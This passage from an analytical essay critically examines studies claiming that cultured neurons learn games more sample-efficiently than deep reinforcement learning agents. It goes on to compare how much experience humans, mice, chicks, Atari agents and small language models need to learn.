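| Image of the court | Human and mouse cells beat all three | Human cells beat PPO | Mouse cells beat PPO |
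| Ball and paddle coordinates | Human and mouse cells beat all three | Human cells beat DQN and A2C; mouse cells beat DQN | Mouse cells beat PPO |
| Ball position only | Human and mouse cells beat all three | Human cells beat all three; mouse cells beat DQN | Mouse cells beat DQN; A2C beat human cells |

The cultures and the algorithms all played at a low level. The cultures consistently made more hits per rally, but they mostly had no lead in long rallies, which are arguably the best sign of skill, and in one case A2C finished ahead of the human cells. Khajehnejad and colleagues also compared the distributions of hits per minute and found no significant difference between cultures and algorithms.

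The human cells also started out worse than the algorithms. In the first five minutes, every algorithm had a higher share of long rallies in both formats that used coordinates, and A2C and PPO also led in hits with ball and paddle coordinates. Algorithms play more or less at random that early in training, so part of the human cells' gain may be recovery from a worse-than-random start. A low start also inflates relative improvement, the measure on which the human cells did best. A player who goes from 0.5 to 0.8 hits per rally improves by 60 percent, while one who goes from 0.8 to 1.1 improves by 37.5 percent, although both gain 0.3. However, a poor start can't explain why the human cells overtook all three algorithms in hits per rally.

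Nor did the cultures win by sweeping more of the court. The algorithms moved the paddle significantly more than the cultures in every format.

### What the software agents could see

The image format gave each network a 40-by-40-pixel image of the difference between the last two frames. An untrained network has to learn to find the ball in such an image before it can learn to hit it, which takes extra training examples. Khajehnejad and colleagues added the two compact formats to deal with this problem. As they describe them, though, both formats leave out something a player needs.

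The first starts from four numbers: the ball's two coordinates and the heights of the paddle's top and bottom edges. The network received only the change in each number since the previous frame, so a ball rising from height 5 to 6 produced the same input as one rising from 20 to 21. If the code follows this description, the agent's input included how fast the ball and paddle were moving but not where they were.

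The second compact format was meant to resemble the cultures' input as closely as possible. It divided the height of the court into eight segments and gave the network the ball's segment and its distance from the paddle's end of the court. It left out the paddle's height, but DishBrain's eight electrodes signalled where the ball was relative to the paddle. So when the ball was in segment 5, only the cultures' input distinguished a paddle at segment 2, which should go up, from one at segment 8, which should go down.

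The image agents are therefore the better comparison for the cultures, even though they also had to learn to interpret images, because they were at least able to learn the game. When the team let them play 11,000 episodes, 157 times the original number, all three algorithms improved and reached high scores. A culture would take about 52 hours to play that many. The long run used only images, so it doesn't show whether an agent could ever play well from the compact formats.

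Matching the number of rallies doesn't match the amount of experience either, so "the same number of samples" is true only if a rally counts as one sample. The cultures' game updated 100 times a second, so nine seconds of play per rally gave them some 900 chances to move the paddle. If the software's ball moved one pixel per frame, it would cross a 40-pixel court and come back in about 80 frames, and a short rally would offer about a tenth as many chances. The gap in useful experience would be smaller, because updates a hundredth of a second apart are nearly identical.

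The team tried to tune the algorithms by varying the learning rate, the batch size (the number of examples used in each update) and the size of the replay buffer (a store of past experience reused in training). Changing the batch size from 8 to 64 made no significant difference. They acknowledge that they couldn't test every setting.

### Sessions are not cultures

The statistical tests treat each session as a separate observation. That suits the 150 software runs, because each began with a new network. But the same culture can play many times, and its sessions are no more independent than repeated cycles from one pole-balancing organoid. A standard approximation for the number of independent observations is

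n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where n is the number of sessions, m the number per culture, and ρ the correlation between sessions from the same culture. Suppose each human culture played six sessions and the correlation was 0.5. The 174 sessions would then be worth about 50.

A result with a p-value of 10⁻¹⁷ would still be significant after a correction of that size, but the mouse cells' reduction in aces, with a p-value of 0.014, probably wouldn't be. The team has put its data online, so other researchers could group the sessions by culture and repeat the tests.

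### Searching for food on a grid

Zhou and colleagues chose a simpler task and put far more work into finding a good way to present it to the cells. A simulated agent looks for food in a walled six-by-six grid. At each step it can go forward, turn left or turn right. It receives a single number based on the smell of the food: −1 if the food is to its left, 0 if it is straight ahead, and +1 if it is to the right or behind. When the agent reaches the food, it gains 2 points and the food moves elsewhere. If it hits a wall, it loses 0.2 points. On any other step it gains or loses a little, depending on how much the smell has changed.

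The encoder sends the same pulses to every electrode in a central patch of the chip, at the slowest rate for −1 and the fastest for +1. Three outer patches, equally far from the centre, represent the three actions, and the agent takes the action whose patch is most active relative to its resting level. A culture that passed activity outwards in all directions would favour no action. To do well, a culture has to respond to slow pulses mainly in one patch and to fast pulses mainly in another.

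The cells receive five regular bursts after a step that earns points and random pulses after any other step. Turning on the spot doesn't bring the agent closer to the food, so even a correct turn seems to bring random pulses, and only a forward move can bring the regular bursts. This may be why the cultures learned mainly when to go forward, as Zhou and colleagues found.

The search covered 1,296 combinations of six stimulation properties, including strength and highest pulse rate. The team tested them on sixteen cultures in two groups, in episodes of 30 moves. It kept 64 combinations and tested those on ten other cultures, with an improved electrode layout. Five of these cultures played 150 moves without a break, and the other five played 150 moves in five episodes with two-minute rests in between. Twelve combinations consistently beat the baselines. The whole search took about 4,000 hours.

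The comparison used the best settings for both the cultures and DQN, and the same number of moves. The cultures scored 1.18 times as much as DQN in the unbroken sessions and 1.25 times in the sessions with rests. They also scored 3.6 and 5.6 times as much as a baseline that replayed cells' spontaneous activity in place of live responses.

### What the controls rule out

To see whether the cells were learning, Zhou and colleagues counted how often a culture chose the action that the signal called for. Choosing at random would be right 33 percent of the time. These are the percentages for the sessions with rests:

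| Episode | Best 1% | Best 10% | Worst 1% | No cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 | 35 | 21 | 7 |
| 2 | 33 | 35 | 19 | 10 |
| 3 | 36 | 36 | 20 | 9 |
| 4 | 39 | 38 | 18 | 9 |
| 5 | 53 | 42 | 16 | 9 |

The best 1 percent rose from 39 to 53 percent, but nearly all of the rise came in the fifth episode. The best 10 percent rose more steadily and by half as much. More episodes would show whether the late jump was the start of further improvement or due to chance.

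In the no-cell control, the same software ran on chips that held only culture medium. These chips were right about 9 percent of the time and did not improve, so the electronics can't solve the task alone. However, random choices would score far higher than 9 percent. An agent that keeps driving into a wall while the food lies to its left would score this low. The control therefore doesn't show that an active but untrained source of spikes would also fail.

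The other control shuffled the decoder. The team took the recordings from the best runs, reassigned the three patches to different actions, and recounted the correct choices. The three patches can map to the three actions in six ways, and five of them are wrong. Averaged over those five, the score fell slightly across episodes, from 32 to 29 percent. Zhou and colleagues take this as evidence that performance depends on the correct layout.

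That average could not have come out any other way. Whichever patch was most active and whichever action was correct, exactly two of the six assignments match them up. The six scores therefore always add up to 2, or 200 percent. If a is the score under the true assignment, the average of the other five is

(2 − a) / 5

For the fifth episode, a is 0.528 and the formula gives 0.294, which matches the figure in the paper. Whenever the true score rises, this average must fall by a fifth as much, even if the rise is pure luck, so the fall adds no evidence.

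The individual assignments are more useful. When the team swapped left and right, the recordings kept about two thirds of their upward slope. The cultures had learned something about when to go forward but much less about which way to turn.

A more demanding version would change the assignment and let living cells play again with feedback. If they learn from feedback, they should learn the new assignment too. Like the DishBrain follow-up, the study lacks a control in which living cultures receive stimulation that does not depend on their moves. Cultures on the worst settings drifted steadily away from the correct actions, so some of the best runs may have drifted toward them without learning.

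### Choosing the best settings after the fact

The doubt about drift is greater because the team identified the best runs by their results. If the settings made no difference and scores varied only by luck, following a normal distribution, the top 1 percent would still average about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean. The cultures' winning scores are bound to include some of that luck.

Luck also contributes to the DQN's winning scores, because the comparison took the same top share from both sides and the DQN search was larger, at about 9,500 settings. The effects of luck on the two sides would cancel if they were equal. Luck probably matters more to cultures, because they vary from day to day, whereas anyone can rerun a simulated agent a thousand times and average the results.

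The top 1 percent is also a small group. Its five percentages exactly match 154, 128, 143, 153 and 207 correct choices out of 392, which fits about 14 runs with 28 scored moves per episode. These runs came from at most five cultures. The reported p-value of 0.0005 for the difference between the best and worst runs comes from shuffling runs between the two groups, which again treats runs from the same culture as independent.

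Zhou and colleagues reply that they scored each setting on several cultures, and that good settings worked again on different cultures in different sessions. This is a good answer for the shortlist of 64, because the team chose it with one set of cultures and tested it on another. It is weaker for the final 12 and the top 1 percent, because both come from the second round's own results. Averaging all 64 settings in the second round would avoid the problem, as would testing only the final 12 in a third round with new cultures.

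Selecting runs for their high total scores raises the average score, but there is no obvious reason it would concentrate lucky scores in the last episode. The rise in scores across episodes is therefore better evidence of learning than the lead over DQN is.

### How much practice each side had

Each learner's 150 moves exclude the earlier play used to find productive settings. For the cells, the first round of that search alone used 30 moves for each of 1,296 combinations, and the team relied only on scores from at least four cultures, so the search took at least about 155,000 moves. For DQN, testing 9,500 settings for 150 moves each took about 1.4 million moves. Neither learner would have done nearly as well in its first 150 moves with settings chosen blindly. In practice, the software's search runs in simulation, while the cells' search took 4,000 hours.

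The cultures may have had further practice that DQN did not. Each new DQN started with random weights, but a culture went from one trial to the next after a two-minute rest, the same rest it had between episodes within a trial. If it can retain what it has learned between episodes, it can presumably do so between trials. With 64 settings tried four times each, a culture could have played as many as 38,400 moves by the end. Zhou and colleagues varied the order of the settings so that none would always come late, but they accept that they can't rule out carry-over. It seems to have been modest, since even the best runs scored only six points above chance in their first episode. New settings may partly overwrite what a culture learned from old ones.

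The DQN had a single hidden layer of eight units and learned from each experience only once, to match the way the cells played. This restriction is odd because DQN agents normally store their experiences and train on them repeatedly, which is one of the main ways they learn more from limited data. If real-world experience is hard to obtain and computation is plentiful, a fair test of sample efficiency should let the software train repeatedly on stored experiences.

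The team also trained DQN for more than the original five episodes. Every version they tested needed at least 20 episodes to match the cultures' scores after five. With up to 1,000 episodes, the agents levelled off at about 0.75 of the maximum score. The cultures' scores were still rising when their five episodes ended, so it is unknown where they would have levelled off.

The factor of four is the most informative number in either study, because it doesn't depend on stopping both learners at a moment that suits one of them. The advantage is modest. The software needed four times as many episodes, but that is 20 episodes, or 600 moves, which a laptop can simulate in about a second with such a small network. The cells needed at least 15 minutes for their 150 moves. A saving of that size would be worth having for a physical robot, because the software would have to make all 600 moves in the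 real world.

### Fifteen units together

In October 2026 Cortical Labs presented HIVE, a network of 15 CL1 units, at a conference on organoid intelligence in Washington. Thompson (2026), in *Living computers forge a 'hive mind' and work together to outsmart AI*, reported that the linked units divided the work between them. Edwards (2026), in *Makers of world's first biological computer combine 15 living computers*, gives the company's scores for moving a character around a grid to a target:

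| Player | Share of the maximum score |
|---|---|
| DQN | about 32% |
| Best single unit | 40% |
| Several units deciding each move together | about 70% |
| Specialist groups of units | about 80% |

The single unit outscores DQN by 1.25 to 1, the same ratio that Zhou and colleagues found in the sessions with rests, so these may well be the absolute scores behind their ratio. If so, the cultures that beat DQN collected two fifths of the available reward, and DQN would eventually collect three quarters of it with enough practice. HIVE's best scores are also close to three quarters.

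The jump from 40 to 70 percent is large, but combining several unreliable players improves almost any kind of player. In a second test, recognising symbols, accuracy rose from about 80 percent with one unit to 99 percent with seven. Suppose seven independent units each answer a two-way question correctly 80 percent of the time and the majority decides. The majority is right when at least four of the seven are:

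P = Σ C(7, k) × 0.8ᵏ × 0.2⁷⁻ᵏ, for k = 4 to 7, which is about 0.97

With more than two symbols to choose from, the wrong votes would split among several answers, so the group would do even better. Simple voting could account for most of the improvement, without the units cooperating in any other way.

According to Edwards, the company believes that the groups specialised without being taught to. Yet the highest score came when the researchers divided the work between specialist groups, so it isn't clear how much of the specialisation came from the cells and how much from the experimenters. HIVE also had several cultures gathering experience at once, but was compared with a single DQN. A fairer comparison would use the same number of DQN agents, voting in the same way and making the same total number of moves. Edwards notes that the results are preliminary and apply only to these experiments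 and this one algorithm.

Linking units has a practical benefit even if they don't outperform other systems. A culture may respond well one day and badly the next, and a linked group can keep working if one culture stops responding.

### The missing opponents

Cortical Labs claims that its systems need little training data, but the evidence so far compares them with three algorithms, all designed for problems where training data is plentiful. Several other kinds of software would be harder to beat with so little data.

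An agent can solve the grid task by going forward when the signal is 0, turning left when it is −1 and turning right when it is +1. With three signals and three actions, only 27 fixed rules exist, and this one needs no learning. Its score would provide a useful ceiling and help explain why DQN levelled off at 0.75 on such a small problem. The signal may leave out something that a perfect player needs, or the agents may have kept making random exploratory moves after learning the rule.

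A tabular learner could find the rule. It uses the same update as DQN but stores the values in a table instead of a network, with nine entries here, one for each pairing of signal and action. Suppose it moves forward with the food ahead and gets closer, and the value of that pairing rises to 0.3. The next time a left turn brings the food straight ahead, the update credits the left turn with 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, taking γ as 0.9. Correcting one entry doesn't change the other eight, as it would in a network, where the values share weights. In 150 moves, each pairing would come up about 17 times on average. That looks like enough to learn the rule, and a trial would take minutes to run.

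Zhou and colleagues left out tabular and rule-based methods because they considered these "insufficient for capturing the complex learning dynamics" of biological and artificial networks. They present DQN as a reference for how hard the task is and how well the cells learned it. Using DQN alone is reasonable in a study of learning dynamics but a poor choice for a claim about sample efficiency, which depends on how few moves a learner needs, regardless of its method.

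Model-based reinforcement learning is the obvious candidate for learning Pong faster. An agent learns to predict the results of its actions and then practises on its own predictions, which suits Pong because the ball travels in straight lines and bounces in regular ways. Khajehnejad and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have proposed such methods for this purpose, but say that model-free algorithms often play better in the end and that many faster-learning variants lag behind the originals or need more computing power. They add that future studies could include model-based methods. Final performance hardly matters, though, in a contest that stops after 70 rallies. The same preprint reports that a software agent based on active inference, the theory behind DishBrain's feedback, learned faster. The agent was sensitive to its settings and used more power than cells do, but its result suggests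 that slow learning is a property of these deep reinforcement learning methods and not of silicon.

The comparison also leaves out pretrained learners. An agent that had already practised on hundreds of other grids, with different signals and layouts, might need only a few moves to work out this one. A current language model, told what the three signals mean, could write down the rule before making any moves. A test of how well a network learns from scratch should exclude such learners, because the cultures had no earlier practice on similar games beyond any carry-over. But if the aim is to choose a controller for a robot, the culture should be compared with the best software available, pretrained or not.

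## How much experience animals, people and deep networks need

The strongest evidence that living learners need little experience comes from people and animals. They start an experiment with a developed brain, a body and usually plenty of practice at seeing and moving, so their speed shows what neurons can do after evolution, growth and experience have organized them. How much of that speed carries over to cultured neurons depends on how much this prior organization contributed to it.

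### People learning video games

In *Human Learning in Atari*, Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues (2017) recruited 127 people online to play one of four Atari games for at least 15 minutes. None had played their game before, and the instructions mentioned only the arrow keys and the space bar. The researchers compared the players' scores with published scores for a double deep Q-network, an improved version of the deep Q-network (DQN), after it had played for 46, 115 and 920 hours.

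The players beat random play within a minute. Within a few minutes they passed the scores the network had reached after 46 and 115 hours, and in two games, Frostbite and Venture, they also passed its 920-hour score. In three of the four games they reached the "expert" level set by a professional tester who had practised for two hours.

These results should be discounted somewhat. Tsividis and colleagues chose Frostbite and Venture knowing that people outperform the network at them, although they balanced these with two games that the network eventually plays better than people. Each player was credited with their best score so far, but the expert's score was an average over 20 episodes, so a single lucky game could count as reaching expert level. They also call the comparisons at 46 and 115 hours unfair, because people start with a working visual system and the network has to develop one.

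To find out what else people bring to a new game, Tsividis and colleagues changed the conditions for Frostbite, in which the player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo. New players averaged 356 points in their first episode. Players who had read the manual averaged 1,848, and those who had watched someone else play for a minute and a half averaged 1,144. Blurring the birds and fish beyond recognition made no significant difference to scores. The team concludes that people quickly form a theory of how a game works, and that knowing about real birds and fish hardly helps.

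Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, found that such knowledge can matter a lot. They designed a game in which the player has to fetch a key and reach a door, avoiding spikes and an angry pink creature. Then they redrew it in several ways without changing its rules or layout. A fresh group of 120 people played each version:

| Change to the game | Average time to finish |
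|---|---|
| None | 1.8 minutes |
| Gravity pulls sideways | about 3 minutes |
| Arrow keys work in reverse | about 3 minutes |
| Plain coloured blocks replace the objects | 4.3 minutes |
| Background texture hides where the player can stand or climb | 4.7 minutes |
| Objects look like something else, such as a coin in place of an enemy | 6.1 minutes |
| Every platform and ladder also looks different | 7.6 minutes |
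| Decoy blocks hide which blocks are real objects | 7.7 minutes |
| All these visual clues about objects are missing | 20 minutes |

The last figure may be too low, because so many people gave up on that version that the team had to raise the pay. The most useful assumptions were very general, such as that a distinct object is worth investigating and that things which look alike behave alike. Blurring Frostbite left both intact, which probably explains why it did no harm. Recognising objects also helps less in Frostbite, where birds behave nothing like real birds, than in Dubey and colleagues' game, where a key opens a door.

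Prior knowledge can also mislead. In another small game, people went straight to a princess, which ended the game, and missed rewards hidden in empty space. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### Mice in a maze

In *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*, Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues (2021) connected a mouse's cage to a dark maze and left the animal alone for the night. The maze branched six times, giving 63 junctions and 64 dead ends, one of which held a water port. The port gave a drop of water and then nothing for 90 seconds. All ten thirsty mice found the port within 2,000 seconds. Wrong turns on the way to the water then fell by a factor of about 2.7 for roughly every ten drops, and by late in the night about three quarters of the trips from the entrance were perfect.

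A perfect trip requires the right choice among three options at each of six junctions. The number of bits needed to specify it is

6 × log₂ 3 ≈ 9.5

so the mice learned roughly one bit per reward. They were not just following a scent trail. When the researchers turned the maze through 180 degrees, three of four trained mice still went to the correct port first.

Mice learn much more slowly in a standard laboratory task, in which they turn a small wheel one way or the other depending on where a light appears. Rosenberg and colleagues estimate that a mouse needs about 5,000 rewards, over several weeks, to learn this one bit of information. By this measure, mice are thousands of times more sample-efficient in a maze than at the wheel. Sample efficiency therefore depends on how well the task suits what the brain already does, and cannot be a fixed property of neurons. Mice are burrowing animals,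 so a maze of tunnels suits them.

Counting only rewards also understates how much experience a mouse gets. Ten drops take at least 13 minutes because the port pauses between them, and a mouse in the maze makes about 2,000 decisions an hour, so it has hundreds of other chances to learn the layout. Zheng, Guimarães and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid spatial cognition in mice, with and without neocortex and hippocampus*, modelled mice in a three-dimensional maze and concluded that much of the learning happens before the first reward, as the animal builds a model of its surroundings.

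They also found that mutant mice without a neocortex or hippocampus, the parts of the brain that textbooks usually credit with this kind of learning, still learned routes quickly and remembered them for weeks. These mice took longer to learn than normal mice, mainly because they explored less efficiently. If a mouse can learn a maze quickly without its cortex, its speed must come at least partly from other parts of the brain. DishBrain and many similar systems use cortical cells and lack those other parts.

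### Chicks and networks with the same view

Both kinds of learner described so far had visual experience before they were tested. Justin Wood's group at Indiana University avoids this by hatching chicks in darkness and controlling everything they see. In their main experiment, 35 chicks each spent a week alone with one virtual object, which rocked back and forth through 60 degrees on a screen. In the second week, the chicks chose between that object and an unfamiliar one, shown from 12 ranges of viewpoint, 11 of them new. Chicks become attached to the first object they see, so the group treated time spent near it as a sign of recognition. The chicks recognised it from all 12 ranges.

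The group then rebuilt the chamber in a video game engine, moved a simulated camera around it and trained networks on the images. In *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested five training methods that use no labels on convolutional networks, which scan an image with small repeated filters. The networks recognised the object from new viewpoints 68.5 to 82.6 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023) had already found, in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, that transformers could do as well as the chicks, although they have far fewer built-in assumptions about how images are organised than convolutional networks do.

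The test was easier for the networks in one respect, because it used labelled pictures, which the chicks never had. To get a trained network's answer, the researchers fitted a simple classifier to its output using labelled pictures of both objects. In most tests these pictures came from 11 of the 12 viewpoint ranges, but the transformers still did about as well as the chicks when the pictures came from only one.

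Whether the networks needed more experience than the chicks depends on whether repeated images count. Pandey and colleagues suggest that a visual system takes in roughly one image every tenth of a second. At that rate, a chick that sleeps half the time would see about 430,000 images in a day and three million in the week before its test, so even a week with one object provides a lot of data. The transformers had only 80,000 different images, equal to a little over two hours of looking. But they went through the whole set 100 times, which makes eight million presentations, more than twice the chick's total.

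### The genomic bottleneck

Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, argues that most animal behaviour comes from the genome rather than from clever learning algorithms. Animals are born with highly structured brains, which let them learn very rapidly. On this account, counting only the ten rewards a mouse receives in an experiment leaves out nearly all of its training, which took place through evolution.

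There is a limit to what evolution can pass on, which Zador calls the genomic bottleneck. The human genome has about three billion letters. Each is one of four, so it holds two bits:

genome: 3 × 10⁹ × 2 = 6 × 10⁹ bits

The brain has about 86 billion neurons. Picking out one of them takes log₂(86 × 10⁹), or about 36 bits. If every neuron has 1,000 outgoing connections, which is a low estimate, a list of them all would need

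wiring: 86 × 10⁹ × 1,000 × 36 ≈ 3 × 10¹⁵ bits

A list of all the connections between the brain's neurons would be about 500,000 times the size of the genome. Neurons mostly connect to others nearby, which shortens the list. If each neuron chose only among its 10,000 nearest neighbours, recording each connection would take 13 bits, and the list would still be nearly 200,000 times too long to fit in the genome, even without the strength of each connection.

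Rules for wiring the brain take up much less space in the genome than a list of individual connections would. Suppose the brain has 1,000 types of neuron, and the genome stores a million probabilities for how likely each type is to connect to each other type. At eight bits each, they would fill about a thousandth of the genome, but they would not specify which individual cells connect.

A convolutional network shows how much a compact rule can do. Its designers specify only that the same small filters apply everywhere in the image, and training sets the filters. Pandey and colleagues tested such networks on the chicks' task before any training, with random filters. A 10-layer network scored 60 percent and a 34-layer one scored 76 percent. Their best method then raised the 10-layer network to 89 percent and the 34-layer one to about 80 percent, so learning added more to the network that had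 less structure to begin with.

The main reply to Zador also starts from the premise that the genome can supply only rules. Something else must then settle the remaining details, and activity in the growing brain is an obvious candidate. Waves of spontaneous firing cross the retina before birth or hatching. In *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026) trained transformers only on simulated waves of this kind. The early layers became sensitive to edges and the later ones to shapes, as in newborn animals. So a brain can have this structure at birth without genes that specify it.

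I think this reply shifts the line between what is innate and what is learned but doesn't remove it. Genes still build the retina that produces the waves, so evolution may have supplied the training data instead of the wiring. The simulation shows only that learning could produce the structure, not that it does in a real embryo. Some things are certainly learned during life, such as the location of a water port in a laboratory, which no genome can contain. *Innate heuristics and fast learning support escape route selection in mice* describes how innate and learned knowledge combine. Mice learned the layout of a new arena by exploring it, but they did not have to learn that a shorter escape route is better.

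A culture inherits only part of this. Its cells carry the whole genome, so they presumably keep the rules that operate inside a cell or at a synapse. But many of the rules for wiring a brain depend on a cell's position in the embryo and on its neighbours. Researchers scatter the cells of a flat culture across a chip, with no retina to send waves through them. Organoids rebuild some local structure, but they grow without a body to explore with. If brains learn fast mainly because of their layout, cultures should have lost most of the advantage, whereas they should have kept it if the main cause is in the synapses. The fourfold reduction in episodes relative to DQN is some evidence about the synapses, but it is far smaller than the figures for people and mice.

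### Two hours of Atari

The amount of experience given to deep networks has also changed a great deal since the human studies. By 2020 some agents were training on as many as 100 billion frames of Atari games, which *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) converts to 52.7 years of continuous play. Other researchers trained agents on far less, using a benchmark called Atari 100k. It gives an agent 400,000 frames of each of 26 games, which *Optimistic World Models* (2026) puts at roughly two hours of play per game.

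EfficientZero, which Weirui Ye and colleagues built in 2021, was the first agent to beat the human reference on average within this budget. It learns a model of each game and uses it to plan. In 2023 Max Schwarzer and colleagues reached a similar level without planning. Their agent, BBF, uses a larger network and trains it many times on the same stored play.

Other successors take the model-based approach that would suit Pong. They practise inside a world model, a network that predicts the next frame (usually in compressed form) and the reward for each action, so extra practice takes computing time but no additional play in the real game. This somewhat resembles the mice, which also seem to have learned their surroundings before they had any reward to learn from.

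Researchers usually report results as human-normalised scores:

score = (agent − random) / (human − random)

*JEDI* (2026) explains that a score of 0 matches random play and a score of 1, or 100 percent, matches the human reference. That reference is the professional tester after two hours of practice, and the networks get about as much. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) reports 110 percent for a single model that plays all the games and 114 percent for an earlier system called STORM.

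An average above 100 percent sounds like human sample efficiency, but a few games can carry it. The next table combines the reference scores in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) with those listed in *NASDAQ* (2026) for DreamerV3, a well-known agent with a world model:

| Game | Random | Human | DreamerV3 | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 0.1 | 12.1 | 82 | 683% |
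| Assault | 222.4 | 742.0 | 683 | 89% |
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 10 | 29% |
| Alien | 227.8 | 7,127.7 | 1,118 | 13% |
| Amidar | 5.8 | 1,719.5 | 97 | 5% |
| Freeway | 0.0 | 29.6 | 0 | 0% |

I chose these six games to show the spread, so they don't represent all 26. The agent's average across them is 136 percent, but its median is 21 percent and it beats the human in only one. In Amidar, which Tsividis and colleagues also used, novices were well on the way to the expert's score after 15 minutes. None of the five agents listed in *NASDAQ* gets more than 13 percent of the way there in two hours.

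The gap between the amount of experience deep networks need and the amount people need has shrunk from years of play to hours, and in some games it has disappeared. In others, people still learn far more than networks from the same amount of play.

### Words heard and words read

The gap is largest for language. Children hear between two and seven million words a year, according to figures quoted in *Increasing The Performance of Cognitively Inspired Data-Efficient Language Models* (2023), so a ten-year-old has heard between 20 and 70 million. Current language models train on trillions of words, as *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs* (2026) notes. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) puts the difference at three or four orders of magnitude.

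BabyLM is a yearly contest, started in 2023, to train a language model on no more than 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. Much of the text is transcribed speech and children's books. In the first contest, the winning models scored higher on the organisers' tests than Llama 2, which was trained on far more data.

Some of that efficiency came from repetition. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports a strong correlation between the computation an entry used and its score, and entries that made more passes over the same text did better. The organisers therefore limited total exposure in 2025 to a billion words, or ten passes through the larger set. Under that limit, *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) found no strong link between computation and score in the two text-only tracks.

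In the 100-million-word track, the best new entry scored 58.4 on language tasks, below the previous year's winning design, which scored up to 63.0 when retrained as a baseline. Some entries were about as good as a Llama model with 70 billion weights at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, but all did worse than people on a broader set of comprehension tasks.

The entries are weakest at knowledge of the world. In one test, EWoK, a model chooses which of two statements makes sense in context, so guessing scores 50 percent. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reports that year's highest score in the 100-million-word track at the time of writing, 59.5 percent. A small model trained on 10 million words, described in *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026), picked the grammatical sentence 71 percent of the time but scored 49 percent on EWoK. A child exposed to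 as many words knows much more about the world.

Children don't get this knowledge from words alone. They also see and handle the things that people talk about, and the word count doesn't include that experience. The contests haven't shown that models would catch up if they could see too. No entry beat the organisers' baselines for training on text with images in 2024, and the only entry in 2025 didn't either. Charpentier and colleagues suspect that the way the contest supplied its images may partly explain this.

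### Learning from a few examples in a prompt

After pretraining, language models can learn new tasks from very few examples. Given the prompt "blick → kcilb, stam → mats, frop →", a capable model will continue with "porf". It has picked up the rule of reversing each word from two examples, without any change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning.

Part of the mechanism is well understood. Some components of a transformer, called induction heads, find an earlier occurrence of the current word or symbol and raise the probability of whatever followed it. These heads, together with other components that match by meaning or position, let a model continue a pattern it has never seen before.

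Networks can learn from a handful of examples, but so far only after training on much more text than any child has read. The organisers of the BabyLM contest wanted to test entries by prompting, but concluded that models trained on so little text could not respond to prompts reliably. Charpentier and colleagues cite earlier work in which induction heads appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly 20 to 40 times the 100 million words in the contest's larger track.

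Pretraining does not replace practice in every task. *AtariBench* (2026) compares vision-language models with agents trained specifically on each Atari game, and reports that the trained agents came first in 14 of the 16 games where a comparison was possible. The vision-language models tested included Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is no longer Google's strongest, so the gap may already be smaller.

### What to count

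Whether brains or deep networks are more sample-efficient can depend on which experience is counted. People who call brains more sample-efficient usually count only experience with the task. Their critics reply that a person has also had a lifetime of practice and the benefit of evolution, while a network often starts from random weights.

Dubey and colleagues provide a good case. In a small version of their platform game, 40 people took just under a minute, or about 3,000 inputs, to finish. When the researchers replaced the familiar pictures with unfamiliar textures, another 40 people needed about 6,500. An agent with a built-in reward for curiosity needed about four million for either version. Three thousand inputs a minute is 50 a second. If a 20-year-old has been awake for 16 hours a day and each fiftieth of a second counts as one unit of experience, their life so far contains about 21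 billion units. The last row of the table extends this to a single line of ancestors over 500 million years:

| What counts | Person | Agent | Who needed less |
|---|---|---|---|
| This game | 3,000 | 4 million | The person, by about 1,300 times |
| This game with unfamiliar textures | 6,500 | 4 million | The person, by about 600 times |
| The game and a lifetime | 21 billion | 4 million | The agent, by about 5,000 times |
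| The game, a lifetime and evolution | 5 × 10¹⁷ | 4 million | The agent, by about 100 billion times |

The last row is close to meaningless. The genome could pass on at most six billion bits of what those ancestors experienced, however long they lived. Pretraining a language model with 70 billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, sets about 190 times as many bits. Evolution is therefore more like choosing a network's design and learning rule than like pretraining its weights. And if the person's total includes evolution, the agent's should too, because the engineers who chose its design had brains that took just as long to evolve.

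Knowledge built in by programmers can reduce the experience an agent needs, just as knowledge from evolution does for animals. In *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) presented an agent that forms explicit theories of a game's objects and uses them to explore and plan. They described its use of experience as human-level. In *Building AIs that learn and think like people*, a critic on the Alignment Forum objected that much of the system is hard-coded, that its makers tuned it to games they had written themselves, and that none of it would be feasible for Atari.

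A person and a pretrained language model might both learn a word-reversing rule from two examples. But the person is more sample-efficient when earlier experience is counted, because the model was trained on thousands of times more words than the person has heard or read.

Someone training a robot can reasonably count only task samples, because the earlier learning is already done and real-world trials are expensive. Counting everything makes more sense for finding out whether neurons have a better learning rule, since a prior from any source can be mistaken for one. The matched experiments with chicks are the most informative on that question, and they show no clear advantage for the brain.

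For engineering, it also matters how many tasks share the cost. If P is the experience used in pretraining, N the number of tasks that benefit from it and n the experience each new task needs, then

experience per task = n + P / N

A trillion words of pretraining shared among a billion tasks adds only a thousand words to each. Software can spread its training data this way because anyone can copy a trained network exactly. Nobody can yet copy the connections in one culture of neurons into another, so every new culture has to learn from its own experience, and the number of tasks, N, is limited to what one culture can do before it dies.

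## Energy accounts of brains, cultures and computers

The energy claim, like the claim about data, usually starts from the human brain, which uses about 20 watts, though some estimates are as low as 10. That figure is for a whole brain in a living body, and much of the energy is used for things other than thinking.

### Where the brain's 20 watts go

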